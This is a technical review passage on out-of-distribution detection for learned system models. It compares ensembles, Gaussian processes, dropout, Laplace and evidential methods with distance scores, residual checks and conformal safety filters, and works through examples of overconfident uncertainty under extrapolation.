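*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, ICCS, 2026) tests five methods on a surrogate for a computationally intensive molecular simulation. In the surrogate, an autoencoder compresses the fluid velocities in a small box into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the velocities from it, and a recurrent network predicts how those numbers change over time.

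The training data came from the swirling wake behind a cylinder. The first shift moved the box to a distant part of the same flow, where the swirls had weakened. The second used Couette flow, the smooth flow between two plates, and the third used random numbers. Ebert and colleagues first tested the autoencoder alone, then added the recurrent network for the three most promising methods. The table gives AUROC.

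| Method | Distant wake | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Autoencoder alone* | | | |
| Ensemble of six | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidential | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Dropout | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Laplace | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| *With the recurrent network* | | | |
| Ensemble | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
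| Evidential | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian process separated familiar from unfamiliar data almost perfectly, but Ebert and colleagues had chosen its kernel settings using the same unfamiliar test data. An engineer can't tune a detector this way for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The process also gave the orderly Couette flow a higher uncertainty than random noise, and Ebert and colleagues warn that it may flag flows that the model predicts well.

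The low scores also have specific causes. The dropout rate was only 0.001, chosen to protect accuracy, which left little randomness to measure. The Laplace version treated at most 30 weights in the last layer as uncertain and ignored correlations between their errors, so it doesn't test the full matrix that Forgione and Piga use. Its AUROC of 0.004 on Couette flow means the unfamiliar flow almost always had a lower uncertainty score than familiar ones.

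The ensemble's decline came from a mismatch between its parts. All the recurrent networks had learned from one autoencoder's compressed version of the flow, but the full ensemble also paired them with other autoencoders, which compress the same flow differently. This created disagreement unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each pair together would help.

### Matching the method to the budget

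For a small system model, an ensemble of complete models, each trained from start to finish, is a sensible default for flagging whole unfamiliar sequences. The NVIDIA result on estates supports this choice, and an extra hour of training matters little for a model the size of the circuit's. If the extra training would take too long, the Laplace method needs only the model already trained.

A Gaussian process on learned features suits a large model that the engineer can train only once and must query quickly. In NVIDIA's set-up it needed one network evaluation per case, compared with five for the ensemble and 20 for dropout. It was a better flag than dropout in both NVIDIA tests and in Ebert's. It is unclear whether it is better than an ensemble, because the ensemble did better on the estates and the Gaussian process did better on the molecular flow only after favourable tuning. With a few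 hundred recordings and a handful of inputs, the engineer can use an exact Gaussian process, which needs no learned features and avoids the risk of collapse.

Dropout takes the least computation to get several complete predictions from one large network. This helps when a decision depends on a total, such as the drag on a car or the heating energy for a night, because the engineer can compute the total for each pass and look at the spread. An ensemble allows the same calculation, which on NVIDIA's cars gave a drag uncertainty 15 to 22 times as large as treating errors at different points as independent. Of the three main methods, dropout has the weakest case for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

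Evidential networks are fast, but in Ebert's test they had the largest prediction errors, and their detection ranged from poor to excellent for a single surrogate. They make sense mainly when there is time for only one forward pass and the engineer can check the ranking on realistic unfamiliar cases.

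## Comparison with detectors that score the input or check measured outputs

Some detectors don't use the model's uncertainty. One kind measures how far a new input lies from the recorded inputs. It can warn as early as an uncertainty-based detector, but it ignores the model's predictions. Another kind waits for the true output and checks the model's error. It warns later, but it can reveal a change in the system that doesn't affect the inputs.

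### Scores that need only the input

A range check stores the lowest and highest training value of each input and flags anything outside those limits. It needs no system model, and its alarms are easy to explain. But it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within their limits. Suppose that in the heated room's recordings, the outdoor temperature averages 5 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the heating power averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that their correlation is −0.9, because the controller heats more on colder nights. A plan to heat at 0.7 when it is 10 °C outside passes the range check, although the recordings contain almost no such case.

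The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the vector of inputs, μ is their average in the training data and C is their covariance matrix. On the 10 °C night, heating at 0.7 gives d² = 20 and heating at 0.3 gives d² = 1.05, although both powers are one standard deviation from the average.

This distance works best when the recordings form a single cloud. If they come only from January and July, a mild April night lies near the overall average and gets a low score, although nothing like it was in the data. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest recorded inputs, or to the k-th closest. A density model estimates how common inputs like the new one are and flags the rare ones. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. A flow is a neural network that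 learns to transform the training data into a bell curve, where unusual points are easy to score.

These flexible scores tend to need more data as the number of inputs grows. In Mittag and colleagues' tests on simulated faults, kernel density estimation had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on a moon lander with 8 state variables (0.82 against 0.75), but a much lower one on a humanoid with 45 (0.67 against 0.96).

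### Where distance and uncertainty coincide

For a linear regression, the epistemic variance is itself a Mahalanobis distance. Take N training points with gradients g, which in a linear regression are simply the regressors, and let M be the average of g gᵀ over those points. With a negligible prior, the epistemic variance at a new point is

g\*ᵀ P g\* = (1/(βN)) · g\*ᵀ M⁻¹ g\*

The factor on the right, g\*ᵀ M⁻¹ g\*, is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from the origin because M is calculated without subtracting the average. The noise variance 1/β and the number of points N are the same for every new input, so the two scores rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC.

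In the cubic example, the squared distance is 2 at u = 1 and 712 at u = 2. Both are 100 times the leverage because there are 100 training points.

The distance is measured from the origin because a model without a constant term predicts zero there whatever its weights, and so has no uncertainty. Adding a constant term changes the variance to (1 + d²)/(βN), where d is the ordinary distance from the average. A prior on the weights adds τ/(βN) to each diagonal entry of M. Statisticians often make the same kind of correction to a covariance matrix to keep its inverse stable.

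The result also covers some Gaussian processes. *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Marco, Morley and Tomlin, 2023) uses one built from 1,500 cosine waves with uncertain weights. That process's variance has the same form, with the values of the cosine waves as the regressors.

### Where they part

The two scores differ when the distance uses the raw inputs and the variance uses the model's gradients. The toy room's heat loss depends only on the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. With the heating off, the model therefore has the same gradient for a room at 30 °C on a 10 °C night as for a room at 20 °C on a 0 °C night, and both one-step predictions have an epistemic standard deviation of 0.01 °C. But if the recorded indoor temperatures average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a room at 30 °C is 20 standard deviations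 above the average.

If the equation still holds at 30 °C, the room cools by 0.2 °C as the model predicts, so the distance score raises a false alarm. If people open the windows when the room gets that hot, the distance score is right to raise an alarm, and the variance misses the problem. The variance weights each unfamiliar direction by its effect on the predicted output, but it uses the model's equations to calculate that effect.

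A distance score also reacts to anything else in the input list. If the log includes the voltage of the thermometer's battery, replacing the battery may make an ordinary night look unfamiliar. It won't change the uncertainty of a model that doesn't use the voltage. But in a linear regression that includes the voltage, an unusual value raises the variance too, because the data can't rule out that voltage has a small effect.

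*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* measures how much irrelevant feature directions harm a distance score in image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others. With a system model, an engineer can instead use the recorded outputs to find the directions that matter for the prediction.

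### Three scores in a world model

Yu and colleagues compared three scores on world models: a nearest-neighbour distance, a flow and ensemble disagreement. These models compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. The simulated task was to steer a car past an obstacle at constant speed, and the training data contained only collision-free drives. A random controller proposed steering commands, and a filter replaced any command that scored above the threshold with the lowest-scoring alternative from a random sample. They also tried the scores on a real robot with two cameras, using an hour of collision-free driving as training data.

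| Score | Simulated car, ordinary model | Simulated car, modified model | Real robot, ordinary model | Real robot, modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The figures are shares of safe runs, out of 200 for the car and 50 for the robot. Disagreement did worst with the ordinary model, even though it rejected the most commands in both tasks. In the simulation it rejected 46% of commands, compared with 31% for the flow.

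Yu and colleagues trace many of the misses to the training data. Near the obstacle, the recordings contain only the few commands that avoid it, so the model never learns how much steering matters there and predicts almost the same next state for every command. Even when a command turns into the obstacle, the predicted state resembles the recorded ones, and the score stays low. On average, the nearest-neighbour score stayed below its threshold however far the command was from the recorded one. Disagreement sometimes fell as the commands moved further apart, because all the members had learned the same weak response.

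They also derive a condition under which this must happen. Suppose the true next state moves by at least 1 unit for each unit of change in the command, but the predicted state moves by at most 0.1. Suppose also that at the recorded command, the prediction error is 0.05 and the score is 0.2 below the threshold, and that the score rises by at most 1 for each unit the predicted state moves. Any command between 0.5 and 2 units from the recorded one then passes the filter, although its prediction error exceeds 0.4. At 2 units, the error is at least 1.75.

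The modified model in the table was trained with an extra penalty for responding too weakly to commands. It raised the share of safe runs for every score, so the scores' weakness was partly due to the ordinary model they all relied on. The distances used the predicted next state. A distance that also included the command would have reacted to an unrecorded turn, even with the ordinary model.

The comparison favours flows for rejecting single steps in a world model, but it doesn't rank the methods in general. In NVIDIA's test, disagreement flagged whole unfamiliar car bodies best. And on the real robot, Yu and colleagues used disagreement in a filter that looks many steps ahead, but used the other two scores in filters that look one step ahead.

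### The wrong-question critique

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better distance-based or uncertainty-based scores can't solve the underlying problem. Distance-based methods measure whether the network's features are unusual, and uncertainty-based methods measure whether the label is in doubt, but neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because its training never required features that distinguish animals from aircraft.

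The paper's experiments include both types of error. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. Conversely, familiar photographs that contained several objects had high label uncertainty, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 0.6.

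The paper extends the critique to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, training would determine the weights exactly and the epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. In a test with a Laplace approximation of the last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Density models have a different problem. A more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. In the paper's example, the familiar data are centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model correctly centred on 0 gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left reaches 0.92 because it ranks larger values as more suspect, but choosing that model would require knowing where the unfamiliar data would lie.

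These arguments apply only partly to system models, because their users mostly need to be warned of wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes the same point about classifiers. The argument from photographs with several objects is also weaker for system models, because the epistemic variance excludes the noise that makes an output ambiguous.

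The argument about unlimited data depends on whether the model's structure is right. With 100 times as many measurements at the same two inputs, the cubic's epistemic standard deviation at u = 2 falls from 0.267 to 0.027. If the true curve is a cubic, the prediction has become that accurate. But if the true curve also contains a term of 0.05·u⁵, the prediction at u = 2 stays wrong by about 1.1 with any number of added measurements. More data then makes the flag worse, which is consistent with the critique.

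The uncertainty also remains if the new data leave some weights undetermined. In the image test, only the last layer was uncertain, and familiar images were enough to determine its weights. When all the weights are uncertain, any direction in weight space that the recordings don't constrain keeps its prior variance. For example, data from another thousand mild nights would do little to determine weights that matter only below −10 °C.

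The critique applies most directly to large networks that discard detail, such as the world models that barely responded to steering. Combining scores doesn't necessarily restore that detail. In the paper's test, adding a distance score to an uncertainty score improved detection for some classifiers on images of textures, but produced no clear gain on two other image sets.

### Residuals and the chi-square limit

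Once the output arrives, the engineer can compare the error with the error that the model's stated uncertainty allows. The usual score is the squared residual divided by the predictive variance v, including noise:

z² = (y − ŷ)² / v

If the model and its variance are correct and the errors are normally distributed, the squared residual divided by the variance, z², follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. A residual of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives z² = 0.09/0.01 = 9, well above this limit.

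Because the check divides the residual by the model's stated uncertainty, the same residual can pass on one input and fail on another. In the cubic example, a residual of 0.3 gives a ratio of 8.8 at u = 1 but only 1.1 at u = 2, where the model is far less certain. The check finds errors that are too large for the stated uncertainty. It can accept a useless prediction if the variance is large enough, so a separate flag for high uncertainty is still needed.

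Several residuals together can reveal a small but persistent error. If ten independent residuals are each 1.5 standard deviations, each has z² = 2.25 and passes the single-step check. The sum of their z² values is 22.5, which exceeds the 5% limit of 18.3 for ten degrees of freedom. In a rollout, errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, so a plain sum is wrong. The correct statistic is rᵀ V⁻¹ r, where r is the vector of residuals and V is the full covariance of the predicted outputs.

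*Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* uses this quantity to compute a surprise index unrelated to Forgione and Piga's. For normally distributed outputs, the index is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the quantity's observed value. For a single output, an observed value of 9 gives an index of 0.0027. A low index is the warning sign here, whereas a high one is in Forgione and Piga's method. The paper also connects its index to the chi-square tests used to check whether a Kalman filter's uncertainty estimates are correct.

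Forgione and Piga's circuit test allows a direct comparison between the surprise index and the residuals, because a true output more than three standard deviations from the prediction has z² above 9. The share of such outputs rose from 0.8% on signal 1 to 19.4% on signal 4. The four signals fall in the same order by residuals as by surprise index, but the index was available before anyone applied the signals.

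### A monitor on a walking robot

Marco and colleagues built an early residual monitor for a four-legged robot. They recorded ten minutes of the robot walking in circles on flat ground and trained a Gaussian process to predict its position and heading from speed commands. The monitor ran 20 random three-second rollouts and compared them with the robot's measured path.

They then changed the system in three ways that the speed commands don't describe. They tied the robot to a rope, made it cross rocks, and poked it with a pole. The table gives the share of time steps that the monitor flagged, for their model and for a Gaussian process with a standard kernel.

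| Model | Ordinary walking | Rope | Rocks | Poking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their kernel, fitted to the robot's data | 1.8% | 66.7% | 64.4% | 79.0% |
| Standard kernel | 87% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 97.3% |

The standard kernel flagged more of the disturbed steps, but it also flagged most of the ordinary ones because it had not learned to predict even normal walking from so little data. A residual monitor needs a model that is accurate on familiar cases. In the disturbed runs, flagging fewer than 100% of steps does not necessarily mean that disturbances were missed, since the rope was slack for part of each circle and the rocks covered only part of the circle.

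Their score averages the squared distance between the measured path and each rollout, then divides by a fixed noise variance. That average equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the rollouts. High uncertainty therefore raises the score, whereas it lowers a chi-square statistic for the same error. Marco and colleagues scaled the scores using data from all four settings before applying a cut-off of 0.5, so the percentages don't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would have worked.

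### A safety margin that follows the errors

A residual can also change how cautiously a robot takes its next step, as in the safety filter from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026). The world model predicts the next latent state, and the filter infers that state again from the camera image once it arrives. The distance between the predicted and inferred states is the observed error.

The filter turns past errors into a radius that should contain most future ones. Let a(t) be the share of errors that the radius may leave out at step t, starting from a target of 0.2. The method, adaptive conformal inference, updates this share after every step:

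a(t+1) = a(t) + λ · (0.2 − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With Cao and Bansal's setting of λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the share by 0.04, which widens the radius, while a step without a miss raises the share by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

The filter then judges the proposed action by the least safe state within this radius of the next predicted state. If that state is too dangerous, a fallback policy takes over. The filter interferes little while the predictions are accurate and more when they start to fail.

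The update keeps the share of misses close to its target even if the system changes. With these settings, the two differ by at most 17/T after T steps. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so the bound is of little use for a short task. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include physically impossible states. With the cap, their guarantee allows more misses and holds only if the new run resembles the held-out runs used to set the cap.

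They compared their filter with UNISafe, which relies on ensemble disagreement, in 480 runs on a real robot arm. The task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and each run replayed a recorded attempt. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both filters rescued many attempts that would otherwise have failed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the best of the three rival filters rescued half as many attempts as theirs. Ensemble disagreement stayed low in a run they examined closely, and also when they simulated a car on a slippery patch.

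In a simulated task with mismatched time steps or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more runs safely, but it takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe. It can also react only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the first large error is itself the accident.

### Scoring each transition

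Mittag and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same faults. Their own detector, ACTI, checks each transition from one measured state to the next. One network predicts the change in state from the current state and action. A second network works backwards from the new state to the old one. ACTI compares how well the two networks fit the transition, corrects for the usual drift over a run and averages the score over 20 steps.

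The main test used four faults in six simulated environments. Three altered the sensor readings through added noise, missing values or a sudden offset, which is an input shift for the model. The fourth, a stuck actuator, was a system change because the detector received only the action the controller ordered.

| Detector | Uses the next measured state | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay (steps) |
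|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | No | 0.72 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.83 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | 0.86 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Residual of one network | Yes | 0.91 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Residual of a probabilistic ensemble | Yes | 0.92 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | Yes | 0.96 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

Every detector that checked the measured next state did better than every detector that did not. The fairest estimate of what this measurement adds is the increase from 0.86 for ensemble disagreement to 0.91 for the residual of one network. Much of ACTI's further lead comes from averaging and drift correction, which an engineer could also apply to an uncertainty score.

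The backward network turned out to be unnecessary. A version with only the forward network, which is a carefully calibrated residual check, had about the same AUROC as the full ACTI and raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Computation time need not be an obstacle, since the full ACTI takes 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for the probabilistic ensemble.

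The gap was wider for a pure system change. When a fault made every movement of a two-link pendulum larger than normal, AUROC was 0.54 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.59 for disagreement, but 0.87 for the residual of one network and 0.96 for ACTI. In a simple video game, the same type of fault gave an AUROC of about 0.84 for both the Mahalanobis distance and disagreement, and 0.83 for the residual. The altered motion probably took the game into unfamiliar states, which made the system change detectable from the inputs too.

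### Choosing and combining detectors

| Detector | Information needed | Earliest warning | Changes it can detect | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Limits of the training inputs | Before the run | Input shift beyond a recorded limit | A slightly colder night that the model predicts well |
| Distance or density | Training inputs or their features | Before the run | Input shift, including unusual combinations | A new value of an input that has no effect on the output |
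| Model uncertainty | A model with a weight covariance, or an ensemble | Before the run | Input shift that makes the prediction depend on poorly known weights | A correct extrapolation |
| Residual with a chi-square limit | Prediction, its variance and the measured output | When the output arrives | System change, and input shift that causes unexplained errors | A burst of sensor noise, or ordinary errors when the variance is too small |
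| Adaptive conformal radius | A steady stream of measured outputs | One step after the errors grow | Any change that makes the errors grow | Caution that lasts after a brief disturbance has passed |

The detectors give warnings at different times, which suggests using them in sequence. Before the run, a range check can catch gross mistakes, such as a temperature entered in the wrong unit, and the model's uncertainty can screen the remaining plans. During the run, residuals can replace these checks wherever a sensor measures the output.

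Considering uncertainty and residuals together also helps an engineer diagnose a fault. Suppose the predicted temperature of the heated room is wrong by 0.8 °C. If the uncertainty was high, the likely cause is an input shift, such as an unusually cold night, and recordings from similar nights should improve the model. If the uncertainty was low, the likely cause is a system change, such as an open window, or a model whose uncertainty is too small. High uncertainty followed by a small error suggests that the model extrapolated well, but the new recording is still worth adding to the training data.

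Each additional detector raises its own false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5% of familiar nights and any one of them can stop the plan, up to 15% of those nights will trigger a stop. To keep the total at 5%, the engineer can allow each detector a third of that, or about 1.67%. Setting a threshold for that rate takes at least 59 held-out nights, compared with 19 for 5%. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses cases that only one of them can detect, such as the open window.

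Averaging the scores is often less useful than keeping separate flags. Mittag and colleagues averaged ACTI with a Mahalanobis distance over states and actions. AUROC didn't improve, and the alarm came 4.7 steps later. The distance was meant to detect unfamiliar states and actions where the system still behaves predictably, and the four faults they tested may have included few such cases.

Residuals from earlier runs can also correct the uncertainty of later predictions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* does this for a simulated vehicle that crosses normal and slippery ground. Marques and Berenson (2026) record the vehicle's speed, its action, the camera view ahead and the resulting prediction error. A decision tree sorts the recordings into groups with similar errors, and each group gets its own conformal threshold. In a new place, the camera view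 helps select the group, whose threshold sets the size of the prediction region before the vehicle moves.

The regions were meant to contain 90% of the true next states. Without correction, they contained 90% on normal ground but only 6.4% on slippery ground. A single correction for all conditions raised coverage on slippery ground to between 62% and 72%, but made the regions on normal ground at least 40 times as large as necessary. With a separate correction for each condition, coverage was between 90% and 94% on both surfaces in four test maps, although the calibration data for each map came only from the other three.

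The method makes a change in the system show up in the input, as a contact sensor on the window would in the heated room. It works only if the calibration runs include slippery ground and that ground looks different from normal ground on camera. If a patch of ice looks like dry asphalt, the method gives the vehicle the small prediction region meant for asphalt.

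## When the uncertainty does not grow with the error

An output-free detector can flag an unfamiliar input only if the model's uncertainty rises on that input. Sometimes the uncertainty barely rises, or even falls, while the error grows. This can happen when the model's equations are too simple, its activation functions flatten out, all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, or learned features make a new input look like an old one.

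### A straight line fitted to a curve

This example reuses the cubic curve y = u − 0.1u³ and the same recordings: 50 measurements at u = 0.5 and 50 at u = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. This time, the engineer fits a straight line through zero, y = c·u. Apart from noise, least squares gives c = 0.915. The sum of u² over the recordings is 62.5, so the standard deviation of c is 0.1/√62.5 ≈ 0.013.

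| | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0.488 | 0.900 | 1.200 |
| Prediction of the line | 0.458 | 0.915 | 1.830 |
| Size of the error | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.630 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Share of the prediction | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

At u = 2, the error is 25 times the epistemic standard deviation, but the surprise index is the same as on the training inputs. The prediction and its standard deviation are both proportional to u, so their ratio is 1.4% for every u. The cubic model, which has the right form, is more accurate than this simpler model at u = 2 but less certain, with an index of 22%.

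Dividing the uncertainty by a fixed constant, as suggested earlier for small outputs, would be no more informative here than a range check on u. The score would double between u = 1 and u = 2, so a threshold at the highest familiar score would flag u = 2, but the score would double in the same way if the system really were a straight line.

As with the cubic, the variance accounts for errors in the weights but not for a wrong choice of curve. A lack-of-fit test on the recordings can still detect the misfit. The average measurements differ from the line by 0.030 and 0.015, while noise gives each average a standard deviation of 0.014. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would reject the line in about two thirds of such data sets, and in almost all of them if there were 200 measurements at each input. The test cannot detect the cubic model's error, because the cubic passes through both averages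 exactly, regardless of the true curve's value at u = 2.

### Bias is missing from the spread

Statisticians call this kind of systematic error bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that methods that measure epistemic uncertainty by the spread of plausible models are fundamentally incomplete, because the spread shows how much the models differ from each other, not how far their average is from the truth.

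Bias can also affect a network that is flexible enough to represent the true curve. Training on limited data requires regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, which can smooth away real detail. Jiménez and colleagues showed this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right. An ensemble of networks missed the true curve on the left, but its members' predictions were similar there, so the epistemic uncertainty was low. The networks also predicted the noise variance, and their predictions for that region were far too high.

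The misfit had gone into the wrong part of the predictive variance. A network that learns its noise variance from squared residuals can't distinguish noise from bias, so it learns roughly

learned noise variance = true noise variance + bias²

When only the learned noise variance responds to the error, a detector that uses just the epistemic part of the uncertainty, as the surprise index does, misses that response. Including the noise variance may help with misfits in the training data, but it can't help with bias that appears only on unfamiliar inputs, because the training included no residuals from those inputs.

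Yen and colleagues found that varying only the starting weights can also understate the variation between models. To measure the full variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from a known system and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks captured only the variation due to randomness in training, and resampling a single data set also failed to capture the full variation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking the model's bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

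*Can we trust our models?* (2026) responds to this argument for classifiers. It proves that if a model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated, its spread cannot encode bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. This defence is useful for familiar inputs, where an engineer can check calibration against true outputs, but less reassuring for inputs without true outputs.

Some methods widen the spread of their predictions to cover the model's misfit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) does this for models that predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces on them. Only 2.1% of the reference energies and 3.3% of the forces fell outside the range of predictions from 500 sampled models.

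The straight line shows the limit of this remedy, because the size of the misfit on the recordings is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. A slope of 0.975 fits the average measurement at u = 0.5, and a slope of 0.9 fits the one at u = 1. If the engineer treats every slope between them as plausible, the predictions at u = 2 range from 1.80 to 1.95. This range represents the uncertainty better than the original standard deviation of 0.025, but it still excludes the true output of 1.2.

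### Activation functions that flatten out

Far from the data, a change in the weights may hardly affect the output, which makes the calculated variance small. Suppose the model is y = tanh(w·u), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and the fit gives w = 1. The gradient with respect to w is

u · (1 − tanh²(w·u))

For a model that predicts tanh(wu), the derivative of the prediction with respect to w, evaluated at w = 1, is 0.42 at u = 1 but only 0.005 at u = 4. For large u, the hyperbolic tangent is almost 1 whatever the exact value of w, so uncertainty about w has almost no effect on the prediction.

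This certainty is justified if the true output levels off at 1. But the curve y = 0.762·u^0.7 is within 0.01 of tanh(u) at u = 0.5 and u = 1, and it keeps rising as u grows. The table is for 50 measurements at each of these two inputs, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. In the last row, the model also has an output weight a = 1, so y = a·tanh(w·u).

| | u = 1 | u = 2 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
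| Prediction | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Error if the true curve keeps rising | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Epistemic standard deviation, w uncertain | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Epistemic standard deviation, w and a uncertain | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.077 |

With only w uncertain, the standard deviation shrinks as the error grows, so the detector ranks the worst prediction as the safest. With both weights uncertain, the standard deviation rises and then levels off, because the uncertain weight a still scales the output after the tangent has flattened. At u = 10 it is still 0.077, although the error has grown to about 2.8. A real network has many output weights, so a plateau is more likely than a fall to zero, but an approximation that omits the output weights could behave like the third row.

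### Compressed carbon

Both patterns appear in models of atoms. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to replace a quantum-mechanical calculation for carbon. Their dataset contained 4,788 atomic configurations from diamond, graphite and graphene (a single sheet of carbon atoms). They stretched and compressed the crystals in small steps and compared the predicted energies with those from the quantum calculation.

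They built ensembles of 100 members in four ways: resampling the training data, applying dropout, changing the starting weights, and saving the network at several points during one training run. In all four, the uncertainty rose modestly as the atoms left the range of the training data, but more slowly than the error. Under extreme compression or stretching, the uncertainty levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For graphite and graphene, this became visible only when they changed the spacing by up to 20%.

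Diamond gave the worst results. Most of the true energies lay outside a band of one standard deviation. As the crystal was stretched, its predicted energy stayed flat while the true energy rose.

Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty fell because the hyperbolic tangent flattens. In strongly compressed graphene, the outputs of the last hidden layer were all at the extremes of the function. With less compression, the outputs were more spread out and the uncertainty was higher. But the outputs were also at the extremes near graphene's normal spacing, where the inputs were familiar, so flattening is at most part of the explanation. Another type of network, the graph neural network SchNet, was also overconfident and in some cases showed the same plateau.

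Increasing the dropout rate from 10% raised the uncertainty for diamond under stretching but hardly changed it under compression. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the curve. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that a rise in uncertainty can signal that a model is extrapolating, but doesn't reliably show how far. Low uncertainty may mean that the input is familiar or that it lies very far outside the data.

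### Ensembles that share an error

Ensemble members can agree by chance or because they share an error. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) warns that five models might happen to agree far from the training data. If predictions follow a bell curve, there is a 13% chance that the spread among five members is less than half the true spread. With 20 members, the chance is below 0.1%.

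More members do not help with a shared error. Write the error of member m as b + eₘ, where b is common to all members and eₘ differs between them. The disagreement measures only the variance of eₘ, because b cancels when each prediction is compared with the mean. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two members, then for a large ensemble

disagreement variance = (1 − ρ) · error variance of one member

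With ρ = 0.9, the disagreement is only about a third of a typical error, with both measured as standard deviations. Averaging the members also removes little of the error, because b remains in the average. The ensemble in the crash test described earlier had this fault.

Giampiccolo, Iacca and Marchetti (2026), in *A novel approach to quantify out-of-distribution uncertainty*, studied this problem in models of systems that change continuously over time. Such models include neural differential equations, in which a network predicts how fast each state variable is changing, and universal differential equations, which combine known equations with a network for the unknown part (Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of uncertainty quantification in universal differential equations*). Giampiccolo and colleagues found that networks trained independently from different starting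 weights tended to behave alike in situations absent from their training data, which made the ensemble overconfident.

Their remedy is to train the members to differ. The engineer picks a region of states where the model may have to extrapolate. Training then encourages the members to predict different rates of change there, while explicitly controlling how well they fit the recordings. COSBI, Giampiccolo's research centre, calls the method Maximizing OOD Disagreement (*Stefano Giampiccolo at CIBB 2025*, 2025). According to COSBI's *Taming Uncertainty in AI Models* (2025), it uses mode connectivity, the finding that separately trained networks are often connected by paths through weight space along which the fit stays good.

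The cubic example shows why such members can exist. The expression

k · u · (u² − 0.25) · (u² − 1)

is zero at u = 0.5 and u = 1 for any k. Adding it to the fitted cubic leaves the fit to the recordings unchanged, but moves the prediction at u = 2 by 22.5·k. If training tends to find smooth curves, every member of an ordinary ensemble may end up with k near zero, and all of them will agree at u = 2. Members trained to disagree would use different values of k. With k between −0.05 and 0.05, their predictions would range over 1.1 on either side of the cubic's.

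Giampiccolo and colleagues tested the method on simulated predator and prey populations, a damped oscillator and the chaotic Lorenz system, then applied it to a model of cell death with noisy data and some unmeasured variables. Its uncertainty estimates were more reliable than those of ordinary ensembles in unfamiliar conditions, especially where the ordinary ensembles were overconfident. But the size of the disagreement depends partly on how strongly training rewards it, just as it depends on the allowed range of k in the example. Large disagreement means that the recordings don't determine the output, but it doesn't measure the error. The engineer also has to guess in advance which region will matter.

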